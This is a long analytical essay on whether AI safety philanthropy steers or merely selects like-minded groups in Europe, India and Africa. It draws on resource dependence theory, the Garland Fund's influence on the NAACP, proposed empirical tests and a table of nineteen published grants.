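Coefficient Giving agrees that the field depends too heavily on it. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) invites other donors to correct the organization's "blind spots" and make their own bets. Coefficient Giving says, for example, that it was too slow to expand its funding of technical safety work as AI advanced. It also says that groups working on European policy benefit from having "identifiably European funders".

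It gives a political reason for that last point. A policy group's funding sources affect how lawmakers see it, so a Brussels organization with European backers will be more persuasive. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't protect the group's choice of subject, since a European donor may share Coefficient's priorities.

Coefficient also reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a group accepts at most half its budget from Good Ventures and has reached that limit, each extra dollar it raises elsewhere allows it to take one more from Good Ventures. A smaller donor who withdraws $100,000 could therefore cost the group $200,000, so the limit shifts power from the largest donor to the others. Coefficient sometimes offers formal one-to-one matches to encourage groups to find other donors.

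These limits protect a group's agenda only if its other donors think differently. Coefficient advises more than 20 donors on AI safety. But in November 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, said the outside funders it advised turned down most of its recommendations.

Muehlhauser also responded to the charge of ideological control, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum that his team spent almost no time promoting specific policies and that its grantees often argued for opposing ones. He added that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with it about the basic premises of this work, including whether AI poses a global catastrophic risk.

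If that's right, grantees didn't have to agree with the donor. That would count against the crudest version of steering, and against the idea that donors select only people who share their beliefs. But a group's agenda can differ from its members' beliefs. A researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely can still accept a grant to study it. That researcher would count as a dissenter while spending the year on the donor's subject. Muehlhauser's "hundreds" also refers to people, so it doesn't show how many non-hub groups disagreed with the donor, or whether they won renewals as often as groups that agreed.

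Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed in reply that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but he thought this much less true of Good Ventures, which funded most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended. His "honest best guess" was that public criticism of Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz could make it harder for a group to get a grant approved, and he thought people needed to know this when deciding how openly to speak.

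Habryka gave no example of a group that had lost money in this way. He and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how easily such a group could find another funder. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team, and Habryka granted that the share could be substantially lower in AI governance. Many non-hub groups work in that area, so they may have had more alternatives than his overall figure implies.

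### How far to trust the testimony

An unproven suspicion like Habryka's can keep grantees quiet even if the donor wouldn't punish them. Some pressure also comes from colleagues. In the same forum discussion, one skeptic described "massive social pressure" within effective altruism to take extinction risk seriously. Another participant with unorthodox views had felt ignored but not censored.

Founders can also anticipate what donors will fund without realizing it. Someone who drops two ideas that seem unlikely to win money may remember only that the third was the best, and would sincerely deny that a donor influenced her. The accounts from Kenya and Nigeria are therefore useful mainly where dates or unpaid work support them. Founders in Delhi or Berlin may have come to AI safety quite differently.

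Testimony from groups that had given up money to keep their agendas would be more convincing. Suppose that a group in Nairobi wanted to study digital identity, a donor offered it half its annual budget to test advanced models instead, and the group refused. The refusal would be evidence of independence beyond the group's own word, provided the offer was firm and no other donor was ready to give the same amount. A group that lost a grant because of its agenda and still kept to it would be equally persuasive. Such a case would also show that the donor had applied pressure, which makes it awkward for both sides.

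A group that wants to work on catastrophic risk has no such conflict with these donors, so it has little chance to prove its independence by refusing their money. It can come closest by continuing its work after being refused a grant. If AI Safety Nigeria failed to raise money for its training series and its volunteers were still teaching the same material two years later, the hope of a grant would be a poor explanation for what they teach.

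## How to tell steering from choosing like-minded groups

A donor can change what a region works on without any group changing its agenda. Suppose a region has 20 groups of two people each, and four of the groups work on catastrophic risk. Those four groups have 8 of the region's 40 people, or 20%. If a donor pays them to triple their staff, they have 24 of 56, or 43%. If a fifth group then switches to catastrophic risk in response to the money and grows to the same size, the share reaches 30 of 60, or 50%.

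Selection accounts for about 23 of the 30 percentage points, and the fifth group accounts for the other 7. Those 7 are only partly due to its change of subject, because the group also hired people. If its two people had changed subject without hiring anyone, the share would have been 26 out of 56, or 46%.

Both sides could cite this region as evidence. One donor's money has more than doubled the share of people there working on catastrophic risk, the shift critics complain about. But 19 of the 20 groups kept their agendas, and the number of people working on everything else has fallen only from 32 to 30.

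The final share doesn't show how the region reached it, since it would also be 50% if no group had grown and six had switched. Inferring what individuals did from a total like this is called the ecological fallacy. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, illustrate it with a 1950 finding that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were on average less literate than natives. A count of AI researchers in Nairobi or Berlin could mislead in the same way, so evidence of steering has to come from individual groups.

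### Why a group might give way

Resource dependence theory is the standard account of how money gives outsiders power over an organization. Pfeffer and Salancik developed it in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), mainly to explain how companies behave. Its core claim is that organizations tend to comply with whoever controls the resources they need. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, three factors determine an organization's dependence: how important the resource is, how freely its holder can decide who gets it, and how few others control it. Coefficient Giving's large share of AI safety money bears only on the third factor.

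A grant's importance is hard to measure from its size alone. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review of the evidence, Nienhüser (2008) explains that a resource is critical if the organization could not keep working without it, even if it is a small part of the total. A grant that covers 15% of a group's budget could be critical if it pays a salary that no other donor will cover.

The theory also describes how organizations respond to pressure. They can comply, but this invites further demands because the funder concludes that pressure works. They can also look for other sources of money or make it appear that they have met the demand. For example, a group might put "catastrophic risk" in the title of a report on welfare algorithms but otherwise write the report it had already planned, and someone counting titles would mistake this for steering.

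But as Nienhüser points out, the theory doesn't predict when an organization will comply and when it will resist. A group's dependence on a donor can therefore show that the donor could have steered it, but not that the donor did. The theory also fits nonprofits imperfectly. Much of its early evidence came from industry-level data on company mergers and shared board members. It assumes that an organization's leaders want to protect their autonomy, but a founder who already shares a donor's aims may have no reason to. Dependence can also be mutual, as Davis and Cobb note. A donor who wants AI safety work done in East Africa has few groups to choose from, which gives those groups some bargaining power.

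### Selection and restricted grants

Choosing a like-minded group leaves fairly clear evidence, because the group's work before its first contact with the donor should differ from its later work only in quantity.

Restricted grants and calls for proposals are the easiest kind of donor influence to study, because the donor's chosen subject is often public. But a call can attract groups that were already working on that subject, in which case the donor is selecting like-minded groups rather than steering them.

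Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how far money can move scientists from one topic to another. The US National Institutes of Health lets biomedical scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets money aside for topics it chooses. Myers compared the text of these targeted calls with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied. Getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, a modest amount, took about a fourfold increase in expected funding. In the 2018 version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), that came to an extra $1 million a year.

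This money changes the direction of scientists' research surprisingly little. In one of Myers's examples, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A one-standard-deviation change is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Similarity to past work also affected whether scientists applied far more than the size of the award did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose past work was most similar to a funding call had about 100 times the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile.

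If AI safety groups behaved like these scientists, most responses to a donor's call would come from groups already working on or near its subject. Steering other groups toward that subject would be expensive, and the change might not last. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, reports in a summary of the earlier version that many of the scientists returned to their main interests once the award ended.

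There are several reasons to think that a small non-hub group would be cheaper to move:

- Biomedical scientists have laboratories to adapt, where a single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000. A policy group mostly needs time to read.
- Scientists who ignore a call can still ask the NIH to fund their own topics. A group may have no other funder to ask.
- A fourfold increase is enormous for a laboratory, but the ILINA Program's second known grant was almost sixty times its first.
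- NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to fill gaps in neglected areas. Scientists may find these areas less attractive than average, which would raise the price of moving them there.

Some founders, however, chose their subject for moral reasons. Someone who thinks that advanced AI could kill billions of people, or that a welfare algorithm is starving her neighbors, may be less willing to change subjects for funding than a virologist choosing between viruses. The NIH result suggests that a change in a group's work after a funding call isn't necessarily steering, but its fourfold figure shouldn't be applied to groups in Nairobi or Delhi.

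### A donor that redirected its grantee

The American civil rights movement provides a much better-documented example of steering. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Francis argues that the Garland Fund, the biggest funder of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), moved the organization away from its campaign against lynching and toward a campaign against segregated schools. She calls this "movement capture," a process in which private funders use their money to shape the agendas of vulnerable organizations.

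At first, the fund chose to support a like-minded group. In 1922 and 1923 it gave the NAACP $2,500, and then another $865.50, to publicize an anti-lynching bill that the organization was already fighting for. Charles Garland, whose inheritance paid for the fund, had told its directors not to use conditions to control the groups they supported.

In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the fund's board, advised it to put the campaign against lynching first. In May 1929, with its assets shrinking, the fund stopped accepting applications and decided to pay only for projects that its own directors or committees sponsored. That year a committee proposed a budget of about $300,000, in which the smallest item was $10,000 for work on lynching. A revised plan in 1930 dropped racial violence as an aim and set aside $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars,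 juries and housing. After the Depression cut the value of the fund's investments, the board approved only $10,000, and the NAACP's lawyer concentrated it on education.

Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and coded them by subject to test whether the group's agenda had changed. Racial violence was the leading issue every year until 1931. Education then rose sharply and came to dominate.

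In the letters between the two organizations, Walter White of the NAACP told Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, that if Ernst explained what he was after, "I will give you what you want." When White sent a draft of the program, he added that he had "no pride of authorship." Historians later took a memo from White as evidence that education was the NAACP's own preference. A researcher who has only a group's grant proposal could easily make the same mistake about AI safety.

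Some scholars think instead that the NAACP changed subjects strategically, to survive when money was scarce, and that its interests and the fund's overlapped in education. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, had already studied the funding of Black schools, though with $5,000 from the same fund. Francis accepts that the need for money explains part of the change but thinks this account ignores the racial hierarchy between the fund's white directors and the NAACP's Black leaders. The strategic account makes little difference to the question of steering, since a group that changes subjects to survive has still changed because of money. The change was also incomplete, as the NAACP kept lobbying Congress against lynching on a smaller scale.

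The comparison with AI safety is limited in three ways. The NAACP had worked against racial violence for two decades before its agenda changed, while many non-hub groups are young and started out on subjects that AI safety donors like. The Garland Fund was the NAACP's first foundation or large donor, but some AI safety groups have several funders. And Francis picked a case in which the agenda had changed, so her study shows that steering can happen but not how often.

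### Anticipation

If a director plans around what donors have funded before, the public record may contain only the final proposal. Signs of that influence could include abandoned drafts, minutes of planning meetings, or several groups suddenly proposing similar work soon after a donor announces a new interest.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) raise this concern about technology companies that fund research on AI ethics. They suspect that researchers who need money will choose questions the companies find acceptable, even if the companies never try to manipulate anyone. To measure researchers' financial ties to these companies, they examined the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could determine, 19 (58%) had received money directly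 from a large technology company at some point. If graduate funding and past jobs are included, 32 of the 33 had a financial tie.

These figures measure contact with company money, not its effect. A professor counts as exposed even if the grant came years after the ethics research, and the study doesn't compare anyone's work before and after funding. Of all 83 AI professors in the study whose funding was known, 48 had received company money directly, which is also 58%. The companies may have been paying for AI research in general, with the ethicists getting their usual share. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove any intention to influence research.

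Technology companies have been compared to the tobacco industry, whose motives are much better known because lawsuits forced it to release internal documents. The tobacco industry's research council refused to fund proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or smoking dangerous, but it paid for a lot of respectable science on other subjects, including the basic biology of cancer. Neither industry is a good comparison for AI safety donors. A tobacco company loses sales if a study finds that cigarettes kill people, while a foundation that worries about extinction doesn't usually have a product at stake. Some donors could have a similar financial interest if their wealth depends on AI companies' shares, but that wouldn't explain why they prefer to fund work on catastrophic risk.

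Like the 58% figure, a list of AI safety grantees in Africa shows who had a reason to anticipate a donor's wishes. Researchers would still need to find out whether the grantees did so.

### Training, hiring and withdrawal

If a donor paid for the course that convinced a founder, her first grant will still look like the choice of a like-minded group, because she already wants to do the work it funds. CVs and lists of past fellows can reveal the connection. In an older group, a change of subject soon after a change of director is a sign of steering. According to Nienhüser, Pfeffer and Salancik thought that outside power changed organizations mainly through the choice of executives.

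Hiring could affect the amount of work on present harms more than steering does. In the 20-group example, the first four groups hired 16 people from outside the region's field. Suppose instead that they had hired one of the two people at each of the other 16 groups. Then 24 of the 40 people, or 60%, would work on catastrophic risk, and the number working on everything else would have halved from 32 to 16. A local critic would have good reason to be upset, but a study of agendas would miss the change because no group would have changed its agenda.

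Donors can also help create a whole field for groups to join. The sociologist Tim Bartley examined foundations as field builders in a 2007 study of forest certification, in which independent bodies certify that timber comes from well-managed forests. But foundations were not the only cause. In *Certifying Forests and Factories*, an earlier comparison of forestry with the clothing industry, Bartley (2003) traced the rise of certification in both to activists' campaigns against companies and to the political setting of the time. He paid particular attention to "roads not taken," the alternatives available early on. For AI safety, that would mean asking what kinds of work were possible in Delhi or Brussels before donors arrived, and whether interest in advanced AI also grew in places they ignored. The comparison is limited because a gradual change in which risks people discuss is harder to date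 than the arrival of a certification system with specific rules and labels.

When a donor ends a grant or leaves a subject, the group has to shrink, close or find work that someone else will pay for. End dates, layoffs and abandoned projects seldom show why the donor left, though the motive is sometimes plain. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Imperial Tobacco stopped supporting an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Other institutions that take such money can learn from a case like this without being threatened themselves.

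A region's work can also shift toward catastrophic risk because other funders withdraw, even if AI safety donors do nothing. If eight of the 16 groups working on other subjects lost their funders and closed, the original four groups would have 8 people out of 24. Their share would rise from 20% to 33% without any new money. A critic who measured only the share would wrongly blame AI safety donors for the increase.

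### Three tests

One test is to compare a group's work before and after a grant, as Francis did with the NAACP. The comparison should start well before the group first applied, because it may have changed its plans in anticipation of the grant, and continue after the grant ends, to see whether the group returns to its earlier subjects. The researcher also has to read the work itself, because a group can give an old project a new title or ask a new question about an old topic.

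The comparison also has to account for changes that affected all groups. Suppose a group spent 20% of its time on catastrophic risk before a grant and 60% after it. If similar groups without the grant went from 20% to 45% in the same years, perhaps because of ChatGPT, the grant could account for only 15 points of the 40-point increase. Some of those 15 points could still be due to selection, if the donor picked a group that was already about to change.

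Another test compares groups that won a grant with groups that applied and lost. It works best when the donor ranked the two almost equally. If the unsuccessful applicants still pursue the subject they proposed, using volunteers or other money, they probably chose it themselves. If they go back to working on surveillance or welfare payments while the winners stay with catastrophic risk, the money is affecting what groups work on.

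This test misses anticipation almost entirely, because the unsuccessful applicants also shaped their plans in the hope of winning. It can also mislead if some of them close, because a closed group has no later agenda to measure and the survivors are likely to be those with the most commitment or the most alternatives. Researchers could apply the same method to training by following people a fellowship narrowly accepted or rejected and recording what they worked on several years later. Both versions require a list of unsuccessful applicants, which normally only the donor has.

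The third test compares similar groups that have different funders. Two policy groups of the same age and size in the same city might differ mainly in their funding, with one relying on AI safety grants and the other on a human rights foundation. If their agendas diverge after the money arrives, that is a sign of steering, though the founders may have approached donors who already shared their beliefs. The comparison is more convincing when a group loses its funder for reasons unrelated to its own work, as when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, provided the group didn't move to another donor with the same priorities.

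The small number of groups limits all three tests. In a region with five funded groups, one group changing its agenda moves the result by 20 percentage points, and an average over so few groups can't separate a donor's influence from one director changing their mind. A researcher would also need the minutes and letters.

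## What donors have funded outside the hubs

Minutes and letters are private, but several AI safety donors publish lists of their grants. These lists show what a donor wanted to fund, but not whether the recipient would have worked on something else without the money. The table later in this section covers 19 published grants for AI work in continental Europe, India and Africa, none of which has the stated purpose of addressing a present harm.

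### Policy and research in Europe

The grant with the most explicit purpose was for work with the OECD, the Paris organization through which mostly rich democracies coordinate policy. Open Philanthropy recommended €720,000 (about $770,000) for a project that the London grantmaker Longview Philanthropy was carrying out with the OECD. The project aimed to develop policies that could reduce existential risks from AI, which would not have included a study of biased welfare algorithms.

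The OECD hardly depends on such grants, because its member governments pay for most of its work. But officials need staff time to take up a new subject, and outside money can pay for it. The grant page leaves out who first proposed the project. If Longview did, a private donor helped put existential risk on the agenda of an intergovernmental body, whereas if OECD officials did, the donor backed an idea they already had.

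Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $301,600 grant to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, to coordinate organizations working on AI policy and biosecurity. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made the grant from its fund for global catastrophic risks. Future Matters runs standing groups in which about 130 organizations share information and align their strategies. When Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, which can break into computer networks on its own, dozens of organizations each had to follow events and decide whether to respond, and some of their public statements contradicted one another. Founders Pledge wants them to handle the next major release together.

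Some of the demand for coordination came from the organizations themselves. Future Matters took over two of the international groups from previous hosts that couldn't keep them going. Still, donor-funded coordination meetings can spread an agenda to groups that never receive a grant. If most of the 130 organizations plan their month around a new model, a small member may feel pressure from the others to do the same, even if it had planned to work on something local.

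The largest grant in the table is $1,461,194 over two years in general support for the Simon Institute in Geneva. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* describes a think tank that tries to reduce global catastrophic risks through multilateral governance. Good Ventures' page for the same grant describes the institute's work as international cooperation over frontier AI. This difference doesn't establish that the institute narrowed its work from catastrophic risks in general to AI, because both descriptions come from the donors' side and their staff may simply have rewritten a summary.

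Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work* records a $110,000 grant to the Observatorio for policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. Open Philanthropy also recommended $212,510 over two years for the group's AI Risk Explorer, a website that collects information on AI risk scenarios for policymakers and researchers. The group has catastrophic risk in its name, which suggests that Open Philanthropy chose it for an existing interest rather than changing its agenda, though founders can choose a name with donors in mind.

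Universities received money for narrower tasks. ETH Zürich got $130,000 to test whether AI agents can design attacks that defeat published defenses. The project's leader, Florian Tramèr, had studied such attacks for years, so the donor seems to have chosen a specialist and funded more of his existing line of work. The University of Jena received €786,060, about $829,000, to test whether AI agents can work out the structure of organic molecules. Open Philanthropy mentions no danger in its description of the grant. The test could help show whether AI makes chemical weapons easier to build, but it could also only measure how useful AI is to chemists.

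### Training

In January 2025, Training for Good received $461,069 for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship and its own running costs. Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* describes two grants that together pay for two cohorts of a seven-month program that helps people start careers focused on emerging technologies. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* (2025) lists the same amount and purpose.

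Neither description mentions extinction or catastrophe, but Open Philanthropy filed the grants under potential risks from advanced AI, so its reason for funding them was narrower than the purpose it stated. A fellow who took a job on data protection or platform rules could still count as a success for the program, though perhaps less of one for the donor.

Critics of the EU's AI Office worry about programs like this one because their effects would appear years later in the choices of officials and advisers. At about $230,000 per cohort, including the organization's running costs, the program would be a cheap way to influence policy if it changed what fellows went on to do, but it would have much less influence if most of them were heading for the same jobs anyway. The size of the grant doesn't show which is the case. Open Philanthropy also recommended $140,382 for AI safety bootcamps run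 by ML4Good, a training organization that began in France.

ILINA's fellowship in Nairobi has a more explicit aim. On Manifund, it asked for money to match the stipends of other existential risk fellowships and to pay for conference travel. It was still $79,950 short of its goal, about the cost of six $12,000 stipends plus some travel. One supporter, Tzu Kit Chan, knew Cecil Abungu's work and described the decision as "betting on the founder". Chan trusted that whatever Abungu produced would probably do more good than harm. This is close to pure selection, because Chan was backing a person whose judgment already seemed sound, and the particular project mattered less.

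Higher stipends could also draw people in Nairobi away from work on present harms, though whether this has happened is unknown. For example, a young lawyer who might have studied credit scoring at a Kenyan institute could choose the ILINA fellowship because it pays more.

The organizers of the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town said in their funding request on Manifund that they aimed to "shape the African AI safety research agenda." They also wanted to channel talent into research areas that the Cooperative AI Foundation had identified, and to inform the research direction of the African Hub for Safety, Peace, and Security. Jonathan Shock, one of the hub's leaders, also directs the AI initiative at the University of Cape Town, which was a partner in the fellowship.

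These words come from AI Safety South Africa, which was trying to raise money, and fundraisers tend to promise large effects. The group ran the program, while the foundation provided research direction and mentors. It is hard to describe this as an outside donor giving orders, because donors funded an ambition that the local organizers had at least adopted. A critic could reply that the agenda still came from the foundation, even if a local group volunteered to bring it to Africa.

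The sums were small. Each fellow cost about $20,500, of which 46% was the stipend. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had given $30,000, and the foundation had pledged $100,000 on the condition that the organizers raise another $35,000. The organizers expected the foundation to waive that condition. At the time, they had enough money for six fellows and wanted 12 to 15.

More than 1,000 people applied. If some of them changed their research plans to suit the foundation's topics, the call influenced many more people than the fellowship could fund. Others were surely working on these topics already. Some applicants came from institutions such as Oxford and Stanford, so the number of applicants does not measure interest within Africa.

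AI Safety South Africa also received $117,000 of general support from Open Philanthropy and a larger grant of $134,000 from the UK government's AI Security Institute for research on how to evaluate AI systems. A group can use public money to depend less on private donors and still work mostly on advanced AI, because the public funder has similar interests.

India barely appears in these lists. Open Philanthropy's *International Institute of Information Technology Hyderabad AI Systems Course* records $7,000 for Ponnurangam Kumaraguru's course "Responsible and Safe AI Systems". Open Philanthropy had invited applications for courses relevant to its grantmaking, and it filed this one under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. A course with that title could easily cover bias and privacy too.

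AI Safety India asked donors on Manifund to support a more ambitious plan. The plan would start with an introductory program combining theory with weekly coding exercises, then add an in-person research fellowship modeled on existing AI safety programs, and end with research papers. Because this was a funding request, it shows what the organizers thought donors would pay for.

Open Philanthropy funds work on present problems in India and South Africa, but through programs unrelated to AI. It gave Data for India a two-year, $600,000 contract to analyze public health and development data, and recommended $597,557 for preclinical research at the University of Cape Town. The small sum for Hyderabad therefore doesn't reflect a general lack of interest in India. An Indian group that studies errors in automated welfare payments could fit neither kind of program, since its subject is neither catastrophic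 risks from AI nor a disease.

### General support and the choice of evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves its recipients more freedom. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists six of the grants in the table, worth $2.1 million in total, all for general support. ILINA, for example, could spend its $369,000 grant on work on algorithmic discrimination.

Twelve evaluators in the round each estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Jaan Tallinn, who provided the money, then decided how far to rely on each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The method favors applicants that at least one evaluator is keen to fund over those that everyone finds merely acceptable.

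As a result, a group's income can depend on who joins the panel. The evaluators worked in a main track and two smaller ones, named Freedom and Fairness. SaferAI, a French group that works on managing the risks of advanced AI, received $307,000 of its $311,000 on the advice of the Freedom evaluators and nothing from the main track. The Alignment in Complex Systems group in Prague got $689,000 of its $706,000 in the same way. The Simon Institute's $400,000 came entirely from the main track. A group could lose most of this income if its supporters are not on next year's panel, even if its work has not changed.

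The Fairness Track is the closest thing in these records to a separate budget for present harms, though it isn't exactly one. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks*, the fund created it in 2024 for applications that specifically target fairness. In 2025 the track's evaluators recommended $170,000 for a responsible AI lab at Cornell, but also $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a mainstream AI safety organization.

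The fund had expected the Fairness evaluators to recommend between $2 million and $4 million, but they recommended $1.8 million, or 5% of the round. The Freedom evaluators, with the same expected range, recommended $14 million. Fairness evaluators accounted for $83,000 of the $2.1 million for the six non-hub groups, and $79,000 of that went to ILINA. This was about a fifth of ILINA's grant, so ILINA appealed to evaluators with quite different priorities.

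Applicants in the same round could mark their own proposals as targeting fairness, freedom or both, and proposals marked for fairness received $14.3 million, or 42% of the money. Applicants had little to lose by choosing an extra label and might gain another set of sympathetic readers. Measuring the fund's interest in fairness by these labels gives a figure eight times as high as measuring it by the evaluators' choices.

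### The grants by purpose

A grant counts as training here if it mainly pays for courses, fellowships or stipends, or if it supports an organization that mainly does such work. Any other grant counts as catastrophic risk or present harms if the donor's description, the fund's name or the recipient's name mentions that subject, and as both if it mentions both. For general support, a description of the same recipient on another donor's page also counts as evidence. Grants that pass none of these tests are labeled "none named".

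| Recipient and place | Donor or source | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Form | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Institute, Switzerland | Open Philanthropy | – | $1,461,194 | General support | General | Catastrophic risk |
| OECD, France, through Longview | Open Philanthropy | – | $770,076 | Policies against existential risk | Restricted | Catastrophic risk |
| Simon Institute, Switzerland | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $400,000 | General support | General | Catastrophic risk |
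| Future Matters, Germany | Founders Pledge | Early 2026 | $301,600 | Coordination of policy groups | Restricted | Catastrophic risk |
| Observatorio, EU and Latin America | Open Philanthropy | – | $212,510 | Website on AI risk scenarios | Restricted | Catastrophic risk |
| Observatorio, EU and Latin America | Open Philanthropy | – | $110,000 | Policy research and diplomacy | Restricted | Catastrophic risk |
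| Training for Good, EU | Open Philanthropy | January 2025 | $461,069 | Policy fellowship and running costs | Mixed | Training |
| ILINA, Kenya | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $369,000 | General support | General | Training |
| ML4Good, France | Open Philanthropy | – | $140,382 | AI safety bootcamps | Restricted | Training |
| Cape Town fellowship, South Africa | Two donors, listed on Manifund | 2025 | $130,000 | Research fellowship | Restricted | Training |
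| AI Safety South Africa | Open Philanthropy, listed on Manifund | By 2025 | $117,000 | General support | General | Training |
| IIIT Hyderabad, India | Open Philanthropy | – | $7,000 | University course | Restricted | Training |
| ILINA, Kenya | Donors on Manifund | – | – | Stipends and travel | Restricted | Training |
| University of Jena, Germany | Open Philanthropy | – | $828,979 | Test of AI in chemistry | Restricted | None named |
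| Alignment in Complex Systems, Czech Republic | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $706,000 | General support | General | None named |
| SaferAI, France | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $311,000 | General support | General | None named |
| OAISIS, Germany | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $251,000 | General support | General | None named |
| ETH Zürich, Switzerland | Open Philanthropy | – | $130,000 | Test of AI-designed attacks | Restricted | None named |
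| Legal Safety Lab, Netherlands | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $101,000 | General support | General | None named |

The amounts come from the donors' own pages, except for the two South African ones, which come from the organizers. Leaving out ILINA's stipends, which have no total, they add up to about $6.8 million:

- Catastrophic risk: 6 grants, 48% of the money
- Training: 7 grants, 18%
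- None named: 6 grants, 34%
- Present harms: 0
- Both: 0

The last two numbers are the most reliable, because they don't depend on close decisions about how to sort a grant. The count for catastrophic risk does, and it would rise to 12 if all six grants with no named harm belonged there. Some of them probably do, including the grants to SaferAI and the alignment group in Prague. OAISIS is harder to place, because it supports whistleblowers at AI companies, who could report almost any kind of harm.

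The 19 grants are also not a random sample, so the percentages apply only to them. Some grants near the boundary are missing because they went to international organizations. For example, Founders Pledge gave $700,000 to FAR.AI and Apart Research to support the EU AI Office by testing how well AI models manipulate people. Models already persuade some users to endorse violence, so this work partly addresses a present harm.

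The zeros are what we would expect from these donors' stated aims. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes its primary focus as reducing global catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A group that wants to study police cameras can see that and apply elsewhere, perhaps to the Ford Foundation, which committed $200,000 to a technology law center in Kenya (Ford Foundation, *Strathmore University*, 2025). The table therefore supports the critics' view of what AI safety donors want to fund, but it is weak evidence that the donors changed anyone's plans.

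General support, which lets the recipient choose the subject, accounts for 8 of the 19 grants and 55% of the money. All ten restricted grants are for catastrophic risk, training or technical tests. The ETH Zürich grant is easy to compare with Tramèr's earlier publications, but a training program that a grant helped create may have no earlier work to compare.

### What the databases leave out

Some grants are never made public. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has no figure for the total of Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund supported 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview offers its report on where the money went to people considering gifts of more than $100,000, so public information may not show whether any of the 18 are in Europe or Africa.

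Small early grants are easy to miss even when they are public. According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure this year, an average of about $42,000. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies grant records from other sites, lists a grant that paid Benjamin Sturgeon for four months of research and AI safety organizing in South Africa. Sturgeon is the strategic director of AI Safety South Africa, but a search for the organization's name would not find this grant. Such grants can matter more than their size suggests because they arrive while the recipient is still deciding what to do.

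Other recipients are hard to identify in grant records because their money goes through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts donations for a project without its own charitable status. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, in California, receives ILINA's money from both Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A researcher who sorted grants by the charity that received them would count $369,000 for Nairobi as money for the Bay Area. The Survival and Flourishing Fund prevents this mistake by naming both the project and the sponsor, but not every donor does. AI Safety South Africa's sponsor is Ashgro Inc, according to the fundraising page *AI Safety South Africa*. The Cape Town fellowship set aside 8% of its budget, or about $1,600 per fellow, to pay for sponsorship.

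An intermediary grantmaker has a similar effect. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* lists the OECD project under Longview's name, so anyone searching the database for organizations in France would miss it. The same list includes almost $16 million of general support for Longview in October 2024. Longview may have passed some of that on to non-hub groups, but Open Philanthropy's records don't show whether it did.

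Published amounts can also be higher than what a group received. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that Tallinn might not complete every grant it announces. Of the $706,000 for the alignment group in Prague, $306,000 was a pledge to add $1.50 to every dollar from other donors. To collect all of it, the group had to raise $204,000 elsewhere by the end of 2025. SaferAI had to raise $111,000 by the same date to collect the last $111,000 of its grant. These terms encourage groups to find more donors, but a group that found none would have depended on Tallinn for less money than announced.

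## What donors have declined or stopped funding

Published grant lists contain only successful proposals. Refusals may be better evidence of steering, because they can give a group a reason to change its work. Suppose a group in Nairobi sends a donor two proposals, one to test advanced models and one to study errors in credit scoring. The donor funds the tests and turns down the credit study. Doubts about the team can't explain the difference, because the same people would have done both, and next year the group will probably propose more testing. If the donor had instead turned down an outside applicant who studies only credit scoring, the refusal would show which subjects the donor prefers but put no pressure on the groups it funds.

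No group in Europe, India or Africa appears to have published a refusal like the one in this example. The public cases are less direct, and several involve American groups or work on animals.

### Why refusals are hard to interpret

Most refusals are private emails that give few reasons. Muehlhauser said in his November 2024 forum post that Open Philanthropy, like most funders, declined the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, and that most of the guesses he had seen about its reasons were wrong. He said his colleagues often thought a project was good but had other priorities that quarter, or thought another donor would suit it better. Open Philanthropy might therefore refuse a policy group in Brussels only because it wanted the group to have European backers.

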